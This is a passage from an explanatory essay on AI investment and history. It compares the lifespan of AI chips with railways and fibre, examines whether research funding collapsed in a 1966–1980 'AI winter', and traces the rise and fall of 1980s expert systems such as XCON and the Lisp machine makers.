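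Perez also doesn't think a good period automatically follows a crash. She thinks governments have to redirect finance first, and that today's politics are not up to it. The computing revolution has run for over fifty years without the golden age she thinks possible, and in 2022 she blamed the delay partly on China and on a financial system detached from the rest of the economy. These may be good explanations, but a theory that allows such long delays can't be used to predict when the benefits will arrive.

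### Chips age much faster than track

Railways lasted long enough to be useful to later inventions such as mail-order shopping. The chips in a data centre, which account for much of its cost, may not last long enough for new uses to emerge. Kshirsagar gives them a useful life of one to three years, because better chips replace them and heavy use wears them out. Arab News' *The AI bubble’s shaky math* also contrasts the chips with the long-lived cable of the dot-com years.

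The companies themselves use longer estimates. Price of Thinking reports that the largest ones spread the cost of their AI servers over five or six years in their accounts, while the investor Michael Burry argues for two or three. To see how much the difference matters, suppose a bankrupt company leaves behind a data centre that it built three years ago for $10 billion, with $6 billion spent on chips and $4 billion on the building and power supply. Assume that each part loses value evenly over its life, and that the building and power supply last 30 years.

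| What is left after three years (all figures invented) | Chips | Building and power supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre whose chips last three years | $0 | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Data centre whose chips last six years | $3 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Fibre network of the same cost, lasting 30 years | – | – | $9 billion |

A buyer who can use the data centre immediately will care a lot whether Burry is right, but fibre took nine years after the crash to fill up. Nine years after construction, the chips would be worthless on either estimate, while the fibre network would still be worth $7 billion. Janeway's other examples are worse for AI because the delays were longer. He counts 23 years from the integrated circuit to the IBM personal computer and 32 from the first modern petrol engine to the Model T. Today's chips will contribute less to the best uses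 of AI the longer those uses take to find.

An old chip is still useful, however, as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost, even if it can't match a new one. How long that lasts depends on how quickly better chips arrive. In a crash, companies would buy fewer new chips, so the old ones would stay competitive for longer. Kshirsagar doubts that this would help newcomers much. He expects Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to keep buying the latest hardware with profits from their other businesses, which would make a two-year-old chip a poor basis for competing with them.

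The more common reply is that chips are only part of what the money buys. DeLong (2025) expects both infrastructure and capabilities to remain after investors have lost money. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections are slow to build and last for decades, and a later owner can use them with new chips. They may be less adaptable than fibre, though, because a power line to a remote data centre is of little use to a town 200 miles away.

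Software doesn't wear out. Many companies publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and those copies would outlast the companies that trained them. Kshirsagar suggests they could be this boom's version of dark fibre. Running them still takes chips, but programmers keep finding ways to do the same work with less hardware, so the remaining chips would be able to do more.

Trained people would remain too, and some might use a slump to try ideas that the boom had crowded out. But skills are harder to preserve than cable, because an engineer who can't find work in AI will take another job and may be out of date by the time employers want AI engineers again.

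Kshirsagar also questions who would benefit. The owners of railways, power stations and cables couldn't keep most of the gains they made possible. Regulators eventually limited what railways and electricity companies could charge, and the owners knew little about their customers' businesses and were badly placed to compete with them. Railway owners, for example, didn't know which farm was the most profitable or how to run it. The large AI companies charge by use with no such limits on their prices, can see which of their customers' products are succeeding, and already sell software of their own.

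This could make the present boom more likely to pay for itself, because owners who keep a larger share of the gains have a better chance of recovering what they spent. But the public would then get less from a success than it did from the railway failures. Open-weight models are the main limit on the owners' share, because customers who think the price is too high can switch to a free model, provided someone still has affordable chips to run it on.

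## Did research money dry up between 1966 and 1980?

Some of it did. Between 1966 and 1976, American agencies stopped paying for machine translation, Britain's main science funder turned against the country's most important AI laboratory, and DARPA moved money out of robotics and let a large speech programme end. The yearly totals for this period are missing, so it is unclear whether total funding fell, as popular histories often imply when they group these events as a "first AI winter".

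The individual cuts are better documented. They also offer a test of whether disappointed funders lose patience together. If they do, each cut should have helped cause the next.

### Machine translation

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated 49 sentences that its makers had picked in advance, but the reporters were impressed. Several American agencies wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, and over the next decade they spent about $20 million on machine translation.

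In 1964 the government appointed seven scientists to the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Haigh notes in his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s that the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored it. Two members worked on machine translation and another, Alan Perlis, worked on AI, so the committee was not just a group of hostile outsiders.

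The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. This was an unusually hard test for a young technology, because the agencies could already buy translations from people.

Pierce's committee still wanted basic research in computational linguistics, along with practical help for human translators, such as better glossaries and ways to judge the quality of a translation. American funding for machine translation dried up anyway. The common claim that the cut destroyed careers comes without a count of how many people left the field or a record of where they went.

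The rest of AI was doing well at the time. According to the National Research Council, ARPA had raised Stanford's allocation in 1965, which paid for five large team projects. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate contract research organisation, opened its AI centre in 1966, the year of the ALPAC report. It soon began building a mobile robot called Shakey.

### The Lighthill report

The British cut began when Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. The Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted help deciding which requests for AI money to grant, as the Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy explained in a hostile review of Lighthill's report (McCarthy, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*).

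Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. He opened the *Lighthill Report* (1972) by explaining that the Council's chairman had wanted an outsider, and that the report would describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading.

He sorted AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines for practical jobs, such as reading printed characters or designing mechanical parts.
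- **C, research on the central nervous system:** computer models of the brain and of behaviour.
- **B, building robots:** general-purpose machines that would form a "bridge" between the other two.

Lighthill thought that categories A and C had achieved something, though less than their supporters had hoped, and that B had largely failed. He expected engineers to absorb A within 25 years and psychologists and neurobiologists to absorb C, which would leave AI with no subject of its own.

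His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program plans by trying every sequence of moves, with ten choices at each step. Six steps give a million sequences and twelve give a trillion. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time, so faster machines alone wouldn't make the method practical. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about this problem from the beginning.

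#### Did the Council want this answer?

Haigh writes that the Council hired Lighthill "with the specific intent" of justifying an end to funding for Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. He relies on the historian Jon Agar, who worked through Lighthill's and Michie's papers. But in the abstract of *What is science for?* (2020), Agar makes the more cautious claim that the Council gave "a preliminary steer" to an apparently independent report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also describes Agar's evidence as showing "quite a strong steer" about the expected findings.

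Michie certainly had local enemies. Agar quotes James Fleck, who studied the field's institutions in the early 1980s, as saying that Edinburgh's AI researchers annoyed other departments because they got a great deal of publicity and did little teaching, while their colleagues had heavy teaching loads. In February 1972, Lighthill wrote to A. H. Cook, who was about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge. Agar suspects that Cook could have briefed Lighthill very frankly because his direct tie to Edinburgh was ending.

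Lighthill was pleased with the result, writing in 1982 that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". This is good evidence that Lighthill saw Michie as the problem, but it doesn't prove what Flowers intended in 1971.

Agar also offers an explanation that doesn't involve a plot. Throughout his career, Lighthill believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems. He once delayed a paper on aircraft noise by sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Given those views, he would probably have disliked general-purpose robots without any prompting, so a council that wanted a sceptical answer could get one just by choosing him.

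The Council published the report in 1973 with comments from other scientists, including Michie and the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who basically agreed with Lighthill. Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few experts, especially abroad. Agar found it ironic that Lighthill's three-part map of AI closely resembles one Michie had drawn for the Council in 1964, including the bridge in the middle.

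#### What Edinburgh lost

The size of the British cut is hard to establish. Agar's notes don't record how much funding Michie's laboratory lost, and Haigh gives no figure either.

AI research survived at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Michie stayed at Edinburgh with less influence and took early retirement in 1982. Two other leading figures, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, left the university, though Lighthill blamed their departure on the department's internal difficulties rather than on his report. His description of Edinburgh as flourishing may be too generous, since in October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of its staff and facilities. Large-scale British support returned in 1983 with Alvey, a £350 million government computing programme launched in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

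A funder did turn against AI in Britain, and the field had made plenty of exaggerated promises for Lighthill to attack. But a quarrel over one laboratory seems to have mattered at least as much as disappointment with the technology.

### The Pentagon asks what AI is for

In the 1960s, ARPA's researchers had to give very little justification for their work. According to the National Research Council, a programme manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the head of the computing office and the agency's director. AI was often a small part of a larger project. Project MAC, an MIT programme to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

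This arrangement began to change in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office. He set up a formal AI programme with its own line in the budget. Officials and members of Congress could now see what AI cost, and researchers had to write more reports to justify the spending.

#### The date of the law

Congress added to the pressure in the same period by restricting defence research. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969), dated 19 November, barred the Pentagon from funding any research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule is usually known as the Mansfield amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. The National Research Council also dates it to 1969. Haigh dates it to 1973, but this is probably a slip, since the restriction he describes is the one Congress passed in 1969.

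The rule was also weaker than its reputation. It applied to all military research, not to ARPA in particular, and only to money that this one act authorised for the 1970 fiscal year. Less than a year later, the U.S. Congress adopted a much looser test in *Public Law 91-441* (1970). A project now needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, and the Secretary of Defense decided whether it had one. The new test covered money from any act, but almost any computing project could pass it. In the same law, Congress called for more government support for basic science, with a larger share coming through the National Science Foundation.

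The two laws also show that Congress didn't slash military research funding overall. Leaving aside emergency funds, it authorised $7.22 billion for fiscal 1970 and $7.05 billion for fiscal 1971. The line for defence agencies, which included ARPA, rose from $450.2 million to $452.8 million. These totals covered many projects, so AI funding could have fallen without noticeably changing them.

The Mansfield amendment can't fully explain what happened to AI. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's emphasis on military relevance kept growing through the late 1970s and 1980s, long after Congress had loosened the requirement. By then DARPA's own managers were asking for such relevance.

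#### How far Lighthill's criticism travelled

Lighthill's report may have strengthened their position. In May 1973 he debated Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. A week later, eleven researchers from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers, and Charles Rosen, the head of SRI's AI centre, then sent his own letter.

The Pentagon then set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. Its members, who included some of the field's leading figures, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Their findings reached George Heilmeier, a Pentagon research official who later became DARPA's director. DARPA shifted money from robotics to research with a definite military purpose.

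SRI lost the most because it had committed so heavily to robots. Building its robot Shakey required basic research on planning, language and vision, and some of that work lasted, including a planning program called STRIPS. But by the time SRI had these results, DARPA wanted something else. The National Research Council doesn't say how much SRI lost.

The Lighthill report is the period's best example of one funder's disappointment spreading to another, but Fleck and Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, disagreed about its influence. Fleck thought it had considerably sharpened the focus of AI research, while Amarel maintained that "it didn't affect this country". DARPA was also already moving toward more focused research before Lighthill wrote the report.

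#### The big three laboratories

Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford fared better than SRI. The National Research Council concludes that DARPA's AI funding for them "did not cease or even diminish much", although the agency wanted more tangible results. That is hard to reconcile with Moravec's story of two-million-dollar contracts cut to almost nothing.

The two accounts may describe different years. The National Research Council makes its remark while discussing Roberts, who took over in 1969, and a harsher cut could have come later under Heilmeier. Neither account is based on a published set of budgets. Even the National Research Council relied mostly on published histories and interviews and made little use of the agencies' own records.

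Inflation may also explain some of the bitterness. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so a laboratory whose grant stayed the same in dollars could buy about a third less with it by the end of that period.

### The speech programme

In 1971 Roberts started Speech Understanding Research, a DARPA programme to build computers that could follow continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it, but Roberts spent millions on it. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, had also led ALPAC and helped to end the funding for machine translation. In 1969 he had published a letter attacking the "untrustworthy engineers" who believed a speech understanding system was possible.

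Roberts wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell, talked him down to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. The system was to get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN).

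A widely repeated account says that DARPA felt cheated and cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract with Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Documents from the time contradict it. Woods and colleagues' *Speech Understanding Systems* (1975), BBN's progress report for the year from 30 October 1974, lists ARPA as its sponsor and ends with the fourth quarterly report in a series. The seventh, BBN's *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976), covers May to July 1976 and has the same ARPA order number. BBN's reports under this order therefore began in autumn 1974, when DARPA had supposedly given up, and continued without a gap until at least mid-1976.

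The sum in the popular account also looks wrong. Three million dollars a year was the budget for the whole programme, not for Carnegie Mellon alone. The researchers lost the second five years of funding, which would have been worth another $15 million at the same rate.

They lost it even though they came close to their targets and may have met them. The programme's steering committee reported in *Speech understanding systems* (1977) that HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon program, could handle a 1,000-word vocabulary from five speakers and got 91% of sentences right. But HARPY did so well largely because its builders had given it detailed information about the sentences it might hear, so it would not have understood a pilot who phrased an order in an unexpected way. BBN also produced a system, but nobody ever tested the one that SRI and the System Development Corporation built together.

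DARPA and the researchers had not agreed beforehand exactly how to run the tests, so they disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. Some of the agency's own managers thought it had failed. J. C. R. Licklider, who had founded the computing office, thought it had met its main objectives but hadn't produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". If Licklider was right, the programme lost its funding despite doing most of what it had promised, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that funders leave because researchers fail to deliver.

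Companies took over some of the work. IBM kept investing in speech recognition. Two Carnegie Mellon students from the programme, James and Janet Baker, had joined its research centre in 1975. They left in 1979 for a speech company owned by Exxon, but Exxon quit the business less than three years later. In 1982 they founded their own company, Dragon Systems, which supported itself with custom projects, government contracts and simpler products. DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984 and gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT also came back, and this time everyone agreed on the tests beforehand.

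The gap in large-scale funding therefore lasted about eight years. That is a very long time for a graduate student, but the main institutions survived.

### Haigh's case that there was no winter

Haigh accepts that some laboratories suffered but denies that AI as a whole went through a winter. In Communications of the ACM, he cites two measures that rose when a winter should have made them fall.

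His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computing professionals. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500. Its membership grew about 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

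Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" levelled off for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. In 1979 American researchers felt strong enough to found an independent association for AI.

He has a persuasive explanation for why people remember a winter anyway. The large contracts had gone to a few famous laboratories, whose members were most likely to give speeches and write memoirs. At the main international AI conference in 1977, at least six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students. If these people had a bad decade, their account of it would become the history of the field. But their dominance in 1977 also suggests that the bad decade hadn't done their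 laboratories much lasting harm.

#### Members are not grants

A programmer at a bank could join SIGART out of curiosity, without any research funding. SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many small ones, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought the research might be relevant to them. Haigh's figures don't separate these three groups.

An invented example shows why this matters. A field starts with four large laboratories and many small groups. The large laboratories then lose half their money, while the small groups triple in number.

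| | Money before | Money after | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four large laboratories | $8 million | $4 million | 200 | 140 |
| Small groups | $2 million | $6 million | 200 | 600 |
| Whole field | $10 million | $10 million | 400 | 740 |

People at a large laboratory would remember a disaster, while a historian counting members would find rapid growth. Both would be right, even though total funding hadn't changed. But suppose the new people in the small groups were mostly lecturers, whose universities paid them to teach and gave them no research money. Total funding would then fall from $10 million to $6 million, a severe cut, but the membership figures would be the same.

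Haigh's figures therefore rule out a collapse of interest, but research money could still have fallen. The figures can also hide losses in particular subjects. Neural network researchers, for instance, found it hard to get money for major projects throughout the 1970s, even as AI as a whole grew.

The count of mentions in books is even weaker evidence, because critics of AI published several books in these years, and an attack on AI adds to the count just as praise does. Haigh's own chart is also a reason not to use mentions as a stand-in for funding, since they stalled in the mid-1960s, exactly when ARPA was paying for new projects at Stanford.

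Haigh calls the figures a first step and suggests that student numbers, conference attendance and publications would probably show the same pattern. Those data would be useful, but they would also measure people and activity, and the disagreement is at least partly about money.

#### The missing budgets

People who believe in a first winter also lack the budget figures. Their evidence is a series of documented cuts, but cuts happen in good years too. Nilsson remembers these years as a boom, which is more striking because he worked at SRI, the American laboratory hit hardest by the cuts.

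The National Research Council's tables of federal spending on AI begin only in 1984, and there seem to be no equivalent figures for the years in dispute. The best available substitute is to compare the two ends of the period. According to the Council, ARPA's computing office had $15 million in 1965 for computing of every kind, or roughly $50 million in 1984 prices. The Council's tables show that federal agencies spent $57 million in 1984 on AI research alone, excluding DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme.

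Federal funding for AI was therefore much higher in 1984 than in 1965, even after adjusting for inflation, so any cuts in the 1970s were not permanent. Funding could still have fallen sharply in between, because the boom in expert systems had already begun by 1984 and could have made up for several years of low funding. DARPA's accounts might show whether it did, since Roberts gave AI a separate line in the budget just before the supposed winter began.

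## How the expert systems boom of the 1980s ended

The collapse of the 1980s is better documented than the disputed one of the 1970s because AI companies now had products to sell. Historians can establish the order of their falling sales, layoffs and bankruptcies and study the causes. The main product was the expert system, and almost everyone cited the example of XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker.

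### Building XCON

DEC let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers from a list of about 400, so most orders were one of a kind. Some orders left out an essential part, and others combined parts that didn't work together. Employees called technical editors corrected each order and drew a plan for the people assembling the machine. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program for this job and failed.

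In December 1978 the company turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not Drew McDermott, who imagined an AI winter). As John McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), he began with two manuals and an engineer's breakdown of the task, and turned what he learned into if-then rules. One rule was roughly: if the program is fitting circuit boards, the next board connects terminals, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then check that the panel has room too. The first version had 250 rules, took about three months' work for one person and could handle simple orders.

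Most of the remaining knowledge came from XCON's mistakes. John McDermott ran more orders through the program and showed the results to DEC's experts. When they spotted an error, he could usually write one rule to fix it and several more for related cases that the conversation had brought to mind. After five months XCON had 750 rules, two-thirds of them for special cases.

DEC then had six experts check XCON's work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others, and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The company began using the program in January 1980.

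The fifty orders used to test XCON turned out to be too few. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About a fifth of the reports were false alarms, so roughly a third of orders had a real problem, though some of these problems came from mistakes in the data that people had typed in. One factory also disliked that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, a feature John McDermott had considered a main reason for building the program. The factory wanted to assemble what the customer had ordered and ask about the rest, and this change took about 50 more rules.

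### The cost of keeping it

Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, thought that upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC kept adding products, and a program without current information about them would soon be useless. In *R1 And Beyond* (R1 was XCON's original name), Polit recalls that most of DEC's first maintenance group knew little about AI and none knew the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. DEC later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

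| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a complete rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

In his Communications of the ACM column on the boom, Haigh writes that the first release had 480 rules. He may have counted only the rules for configuring computers, since the 750 also included housekeeping rules, such as those for looking up a part in the database.

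The 1980 rewrite removed a third of the rules while adding new abilities. John McDermott had written rules one at a time as experts thought of them, so many overlapped, and people found the whole set hard to follow. The same problem returned on a larger scale. By 1987 DEC's staff were changing about half of the 6,200 rules every year, and the company was developing a new programming language to make this easier. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, according to Haigh, who cites the company team's own account, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*.

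#### What XCON saved

Accounts of the savings differ widely. According to Haigh, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, put XCON's savings at $25 million a year. Both could be right if the related system saved the rest. Some accounts give $40 million over six years, which is less than $7 million a year and fits neither figure. That looks like a garbled version of DEC's claim, so I trust the yearly figures more, though both probably come from DEC, which enjoyed its reputation as a leader in AI.

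The difference affects whether XCON was worth keeping. If each of the 59 staff cost DEC $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $5.9 million a year. Savings of $40 million a year would easily cover that, but savings of $40 million over six years would barely do so.

DEC could also spread the cost over many orders, about 80,000 by 1986. A smaller company with an equally complicated product would have needed nearly as many rules and saved far less. The boom made this worse by increasing demand for AI specialists, which raised their wages and the cost of maintaining the systems.

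### Three government programmes

Governments played a large part in the boom. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981, brought together government, industry and universities to make AI a reality by 1992. One aim was a computer that people could use in ordinary language. The writer J. Marshall Unger thought Japan had a more practical motive and mainly wanted machines that could handle its writing system, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI startups.

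Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan helped set off the American response. He had also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two of the leading expert systems companies, so he stood to gain from the public spending he was calling for. He may have been sincere, but the fears about Japan proved unfounded.

Britain's £350 million Alvey programme, funded by government and industry, covered expert systems, speech recognition, chips and better ways of writing software. By 1985 DARPA's billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions, half of them in industry. AI received only part of DARPA's money because the initiative also supported chips and parallel computers. DARPA assumed that existing AI methods would work on a large scale once computers were fast enough.

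Some of this money reached the startups as sales. Phillips found that DARPA's research spending alone accounted for a large part of the AI market. Many customers of Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, were researchers working on "Star Wars", the Reagan administration's missile defence programme, according to Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues in *Symbolics, Inc*. The company's rising revenue, which an investor would have seen as a sign of a growing market, therefore came partly from the defence budget.

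### The order of the collapse

#### Lisp machines

Former members of MIT's AI laboratory founded both Symbolics and its rival Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) in 1980. By 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth about $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58% of it.

LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. It had raised about $40 million from investors but hadn't made a profit since 1980. Symbolics lasted longer, but its sales had started to fall.

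| Symbolics revenue, by financial year | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | $101.6 million | $82.1 million | $55.6 million |
| Services | $12.6 million | $21.6 million | $25.5 million |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years while income from services, such as training and consulting, doubled. Customers were still interested in the machines they already owned but were buying fewer new ones.

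Lisp machine sales fell mainly because companies such as Sun sold cheaper workstations. Tom Knight, who helped design the original Lisp machine at MIT, told Phillips that a Symbolics machine was much better for programmers but cost about twice as much. Symbolics had to cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. It was also running out of customers. In 1988 the editor of an industry newsletter estimated that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world, and suspected that there were fewer experienced Lisp programmers than machines. Graylin and colleagues also link part of the fall in sales to the end of funding from the "Star Wars" missile defense program.

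#### The self-driving vehicle

At the end of 1987, DARPA dropped its autonomous land vehicle, the best-known project in Strategic Computing. Haigh blames budget cuts under Reagan and disappointing results in several parts of the programme, though speech recognition was going well. He quotes the programme's historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, as saying that DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to fast numerical computing. Some of the vehicle work lasted, including research at Carnegie Mellon that later driverless cars built on.

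Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, also cut AI research because he didn't think AI was the next important technology. But total federal spending on AI research was still rising in 1988, according to the National Research Council's figures. DARPA's change of mind can't have started the fall in Lisp machine sales, because LMI was already bankrupt when the agency gave up on the vehicle.

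#### Software companies

Expert systems companies mostly sold "shells", software that could apply rules but came without any. Customers had to interview their own experts and write the rules themselves. Phillips found that few corporate computing departments could do this without extensive help. The companies therefore had to do a lot of consulting, which required more staff for each new customer. Their investors wanted them to sell software that they could copy for almost nothing.

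The choice of Lisp also caused trouble. Most companies kept their data in systems written in other languages, so customers needed scarce and expensive Lisp programmers to connect an expert system to their other systems. According to Phillips, customers used very few of the expert systems they built in the 1980s. That is hard to reconcile with the 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use, unless most of those were built with the cheaper personal-computer tools that came later.

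Even a system that worked might not be worth much. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed perfectly would save the doctor little time. Expert systems were also unreliable on cases just outside their rules, and they couldn't learn.

The best-known software companies shrank or changed their business, but they took a long time to disappear. The British company Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and Inference found a buyer in 1999. Teknowledge stayed in business until some time between 2007 and 2010. IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019, about thirty years after the boom ended.

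#### Company AI groups

Large companies closed some of their AI groups and renamed others. Xerox turned its AI business into a separate company, Envos, in 1988 and shut it down the next year. Texas Instruments stopped selling Lisp machines in 1991. According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the AI winter, some groups elsewhere continued under names unrelated to AI. Rule-based programming became an ordinary feature of database software.

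The renaming was slower than the stories suggest, at least among people with working systems. Senator counted titles at a conference that accepted only AI applications already in use, and found the word "expert" in 6 of 30 titles in 1989, 5 of 16 in 1994 and 1 of 17 in 1995.

### Drew McDermott's scenario and the record

The record fits Drew McDermott's worst case less closely than Haigh suggests.

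| In the 1984 scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles don't work, and Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and changed its priorities, but speech research went well |
| The Fifth Generation project gets nowhere, and Japan quits computing | The project missed its goals, but Japan didn't quit computing |
| Every startup fails | Of the 13 companies whose fates Phillips lists, three had gone bankrupt by 1999 |
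| Large companies lose interest | Xerox and Texas Instruments gave up on Lisp machines, while DEC still had 59 people maintaining expert systems in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | US federal spending rose until at least 1988, but grants later became harder to get |
| Everybody renames their projects | Some did, over several years |

The count of bankruptcies probably makes the industry look healthier than it was, since Phillips chose fairly prominent companies and small ones could have vanished without leaving much trace. But the order of events is a bigger problem for the scenario Drew McDermott imagined, in which failed government projects would drive everyone else away. The makers of Lisp machines got into trouble first, because Sun workstations were cheaper and good enough that customers could switch to them without being disappointed with AI.

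He was closer on the general outcome. Investors became so wary that Patrick Winston's connection with MIT's AI laboratory may have made it harder for his company, Ascent Technology, to talk to them, even though airlines wanted its scheduling software.

### Who lost work

Symbolics had over 1,000 employees at its height. It paid more than was usual in the industry, bought company cars and, in 1986, signed ten-year leases on offices it soon no longer needed. A chief executive who took over in 1988 cut the workforce to 450, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

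There seems to be no record of where most of these people went. Phillips traces only a few people from the Lisp machine makers, who did fairly well:

- **Tom Knight**, who had worked with Symbolics from the beginning, was at MIT's AI laboratory in 1999.
- **LMI's industrial software group** left in 1986, before the bankruptcy, and founded Gensym, which had more than 250 employees in 1999.
- **Ward MacKenzie**, LMI's chief executive, moved to a senior job at the computer maker Data General.
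- **Sanjiv Sidhu**, from Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, founded the planning software company i2 in 1988, and its revenue reached $362 million ten years later.

Founders and executives are much easier to trace than the engineers and factory workers whom Symbolics laid off. Gensym's founders also left while investors were still funding AI. Engineers who stayed at Symbolics until 1988 were looking for work when its competitors were also in trouble and few other employers used Lisp.

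Conference attendance fell for years after 1986, which is evidence of a slump but doesn't show how many research jobs were lost. The main AI conference had begun to feel like a trade show by 1984, so many of the people who stopped coming may have been sellers and buyers rather than scientists. Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the AI winter gives a clearer account of the effects within universities, where grants became harder to get, leaving fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other fields in large numbers.

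Teaching even expanded in some ways. In 1991 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society published a model curriculum that included AI and robotics among ten areas every computing student should study, though it gave them only nine hours of lectures. Grant cuts fell mainly on people who had joined the field recently and had done little to create the hype, because a postdoc's job often depends on the next grant, while a professor's salary and a required course don't.

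### Testing the causes: databases and South Korea

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began like expert systems, as a bold idea that many people doubted. University researchers helped turn both into products, and startups sold them to the same kinds of companies in the same years. But the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

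Database startups also had academic founders and faced wary corporate buyers and the economy of the late 1980s, so these factors alone can't explain the collapse of expert systems. Haigh's explanation is that most customers couldn't develop the skills to use expert systems well. A bank could fill a database with records it already had, but filling an expert system shell meant discovering how its best employees made decisions and then keeping the rules up to date.

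The comparison is imperfect because databases didn't depend on special computers or an unfamiliar language, so the skills problem is hard to separate from the problem of Lisp. Trilogy, a company that former Stanford students founded in 1990, is a fairer test because its product was essentially a general version of XCON. According to Phillips, Trilogy wrote its software in the widely used language C++, supplied much of the necessary knowledge itself and sold consulting along with the program. Its first big deal, with Hewlett-Packard, was worth $3.5 million, and by 1999 it had over 800 employees. XCON's basic idea could still make money after the crash, provided the seller did most of the work that earlier customers had failed to do themselves.

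Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, found that Korean publications on AI and the brain grew steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, with government support. This growth casts doubt on the explanation that AI had simply failed and research funders everywhere noticed. *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter* dates the growth to 1987–1993 and connects it with the problem of getting computers to process Korean. That problem gave Korean researchers a practical reason to continue, regardless of what happened to Symbolics.

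They may also have promised less. *Learning from AI Winter* (Shin, 2018) describes scholars who had watched American enthusiasm for AI turn into "sarcastic disillusionment" in the late 1970s and came home wary of praising the technology. In 1985 they formed a study group and published a newsletter meant to give accurate information about AI. Their memories are some evidence against Haigh's claim that there was no winter in the 1970s.

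The Korean case alone can't establish that modest promises protected AI research there. Shin's count includes publications with the keywords "brain" and "neuro", so it could have risen even if work on expert systems had stalled. Korean AI also had slumps. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* describes the field as "not always flourishing". But the growth Shin found shows that a government could keep supporting AI through the worst years of the American collapse if it had its own reasons to want the research.

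## Do new technologies follow the hype cycle?

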